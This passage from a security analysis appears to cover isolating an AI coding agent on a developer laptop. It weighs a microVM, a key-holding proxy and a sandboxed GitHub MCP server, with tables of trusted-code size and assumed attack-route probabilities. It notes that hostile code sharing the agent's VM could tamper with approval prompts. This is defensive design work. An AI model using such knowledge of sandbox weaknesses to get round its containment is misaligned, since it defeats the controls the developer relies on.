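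Storing many keys in one place affects how many can be stolen at once, as well as how likely a theft is. Suppose 20 sandboxes each hold one key, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing it. On average, attackers steal two keys. If a central gateway holds all 20 and has a 5% chance of being breached, the average falls to one, but a breach loses all 20 at once. An operator can reduce this danger by having each gateway serve fewer sandboxes, or by storing only short-lived credentials in it.

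### A laptop before and after

A developer has a coding agent, a GitHub MCP server and a code editor on a Linux laptop. The policy is that hostile code in a package must not get the developer's keys or run commands on the host. At first, the agent runs commands directly under the developer's account.

In the redesign, the harness and the agent's commands run in a microVM that can access only the project directory. A proxy on the host holds the keys and adds them to approved requests. The MCP server runs in a Sandlock sandbox with a token that lasts an hour and covers one repository. The editor ignores project settings that name programs until the developer has reviewed the agent's changes.

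| Component | Lines, in thousands | Privilege and reach before | Privilege and reach after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 500 | Has all the user's files and keys; reads hostile text | Has only the project; reads the same text |
| Editor and extensions | 1,000 (assumed) | Have the user's rights; run settings the agent can edit | Have the same rights; run only reviewed settings |
| GitHub MCP server | 5 (assumed) | Has a token for every repository; takes the agent's requests | Has a one-hour token for one repository; takes the same requests |
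| Host kernel | 1,500 | Controls the machine; takes any system call | Controls the machine; the agent reaches KVM and some calls by the VMM and proxy |
| VMM | 72 | Absent | Runs without special privileges; handles the virtual devices |
| Credential and egress proxy | 3 (assumed) | Absent | Holds the keys; takes the agent's web requests |
| Sandlock | 7 | Absent | Has the user's rights; takes some of the MCP server's system calls |

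The unlabeled sizes are rounded from earlier measurements of Claude Code (the press count), the running Linux kernel (Miemietz and colleagues), the VMM libkrun, and Sandlock. The trusted components total about 3.0 million lines before the redesign and about 2.6 million after it, only 14% less. The harness no longer has to be trusted, because it holds no keys and the microVM contains it, but the redesign adds three trusted components.

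The chances in the next table are all assumptions. They apply to a skilled attacker whose code is already running in the agent's environment, and the four routes are assumed to be independent. The last column gives the attacker's overall chance of success if the developer makes every change except the one in that row.

| Route | Chance before | Chance after | Overall chance without this change |
|---|---|---|---|
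| Keys and personal files within the agent's reach | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Project settings that the editor runs | 30% | 3% | 35% |
| Harness and MCP server | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Host kernel and VMM | 10% | 1% | 19% |

With all the changes, the overall chance is about 11%. Removing the keys and personal files matters most, because no other change helps while hostile code can read them. The remaining 2% in that row stands for flaws in the proxy.

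The order of the other changes depends on the assumptions. The editor matters more than the kernel unless the attacker has more than about a 29% chance of breaking the kernel when there is no microVM. A chance that high could be realistic for a laptop that has gone months without updates.

The redesign also has drawbacks that are not in the table. The harness now shares a virtual machine with hostile code, which may be able to tamper with its approval prompts, so the developer can no longer rely on them. The developer also has to review project settings every time the agent edits them, and may approve a bad edit when tired. Running the editor's extensions and build tools inside the microVM would avoid most of those reviews but bring back the set-up work that users in Prasakis's survey complained about.
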